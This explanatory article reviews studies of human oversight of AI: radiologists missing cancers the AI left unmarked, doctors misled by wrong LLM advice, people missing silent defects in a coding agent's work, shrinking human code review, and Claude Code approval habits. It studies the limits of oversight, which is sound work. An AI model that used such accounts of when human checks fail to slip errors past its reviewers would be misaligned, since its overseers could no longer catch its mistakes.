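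*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real commercial AI. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged them again with the AI six weeks later.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers it failed to mark | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy scans it marked as suspicious | 21% | 39% |

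The readers missed many more of the unmarked cancers but were not misled by the AI's false alarms. They also looked at these cancers slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, think AI makers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

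Another possible explanation is that the readers had become less willing to call anyone back for tests, which would produce both changes. The session with AI always came second, so the study can't rule this out. The researchers had also chosen the scans so that the AI was right on only 32 of the 60.

Readers' weakness at catching unmarked cancers would do much less damage if the AI left fewer unmarked. Suppose an AI marks nine in ten cancers, and readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of the unmarked ones than they would alone. That lowers the share of all cancers they catch by 3.2 points. Readers would make up the loss if the marks helped them catch about 3.6 points more of the marked cancers.

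In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The harm from wrong advice may not be specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Doctors working with language models

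Language models give doctors whole diagnoses to assess, which is harder than checking a marked spot on a scan. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

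Wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. The same review describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The half who got advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than the other half. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

Some evidence also suggests that specialists catch many mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. They usually identified the hallucinations, and assessments made with the model contained fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists described many of the hallucinations as mild, and a count based on their own reports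 would leave out any they missed.

Expertise may also reduce how much doctors gain from an AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### Results with real patients

The strongest evidence from medical practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results.

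| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The cancers that appeared between screenings are the closest this research comes to a direct count of missed errors in real use. The trial did not show that these cancers became rarer with AI support, because the difference could be due to chance, but it ruled out a large increase.

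MASAI does not show what share of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. Even if that share was as low as in the British experiment, the AI could still have prevented more misses than it caused.

Long use of AI may weaken the skills people need to check its work. The review describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

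Clinicians may also have no way to learn how accurate their system is. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to notice how often the model was wrong.

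### Hidden defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people judge whether a coding agent's finished work is good enough. After the interviews described earlier, the researchers gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and had a visible defect on the third.

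Participants had to run a set of automatic tests before handing in their work. The tests failed when the defect was visible but passed when it was silent. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

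Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.)

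In most of the failures, therefore, participants did some checking. In 23 tasks, they did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they produced output that revealed the defect but did not see what it meant.

Participants were usually confident in the defective code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left a silent defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.14 when they had and 3.49 when they had not. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found it (10.8 minutes vs. 5.8).

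Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest task.

After the first round, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They didn't check more often, but they recognised more of the defects. Both seeing the results and practice may have helped.

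### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

The researchers also looked at silent defects that followed a visible one in the same round. Participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This could mean that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single success is enough to undo the effect.

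The evidence for this is weak. The 9% comes from six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Participants also fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. If alertness had just worn off, detection should have returned to about 40%. There is no obvious reason why one correct task would push it down to 9%, so chance probably played a part.

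The study did not vary the agent's overall accuracy. Everyone worked with an agent whose first attempt was wrong on four of six tasks, a far higher error rate than that of a coding agent people would use every day. The study shows that people can miss most silent defects even with a poor agent, but it doesn't show whether they would miss a larger share with a good one.

### Twice the code, less human review

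*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
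|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite reduced human review, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

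Reversals are an imperfect measure of missed errors because someone first has to notice the problem. If a billing program ignored refunds, the company might learn of it only when customers complained months later. A developer would then probably correct the code with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Code that is hard to maintain may never cause a reversal. Problems are also more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people read the code.

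The number of reversals can also grow even if their share of changes doesn't. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Reversals made up a smaller share of the changes, but the company had more of them to deal with.

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, which could by itself explain why people reviewed less. The study therefore doesn't show that trust in the AI caused the decline. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

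*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in a larger collection of 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use throughout the period. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. Comments per line of code fell by about half from early 2024 in both groups. Some pull requests in the first group probably contained AI-written code too, because detection methods miss some of it.

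### Approving less and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use its agent Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

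These users may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble instead, much as a manager does with an employee who has proved reliable. This saves effort on routine steps and leaves more attention for important ones.

But the higher interruption rate does not prove that experienced users supervise more closely. Users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas users who approve every step can simply refuse. An agent that runs freely may also do more in each turn, so users who interrupt 9% of turns could be intervening less often per action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

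The data also bear on whether trust follows accuracy. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the finding that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth even when better models came out, so Anthropic thinks more capable models were not the only cause. It interprets the gradual move towards automatic approval as a steady build-up of trust. But Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, according to Anthropic's report as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of that move may come from users adjusting the setting to their preferences as they got to know the agent.

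Anthropic has since changed that default to "auto mode" for most of its plans. In this mode, software decides whether the agent's actions are safe enough to run without asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests, which the company takes as a sign that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

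Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the requests if 97% of them were harmless. To tell whether people had stopped paying attention, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests they refused.

### Can stepping in replace checking each step?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and use agents weakens human oversight. Frequent requests for approval tire people until they approve without reading. Agents also produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can follow, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were designed to be missed by people who take this shortcut.

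Their second argument is that people who rarely do the work themselves, or rarely need to intervene, gradually lose the knowledge that would tell them when to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Newcomers may never acquire that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models the wrong behavior.

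These arguments are plausible, but there is still little direct evidence about agents. Part of the evidence comes from studies of other technology and from users' own accounts. The Polish endoscopy study fits the argument about skill, but it covers a few months in one specialty. But if constant requests make people careless, as the first argument holds, asking less often could improve the checks that remain.

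Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish several things oversight can achieve, including detecting individual errors and handover, in which a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its ability. Stepping in when needed may work well for handover, since a crash or a failed test alerts the user to a problem. It works much less well for defects that give no such signal.

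Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system. A hospital could have caught the failing sepsis model by comparing its alerts with later diagnoses, even if no clinician had noticed anything wrong at the bedside. A software company could ask experienced programmers to examine a random sample of accepted changes in depth. It could then estimate how many defects get through, which it can't do from approval rates or reversals.
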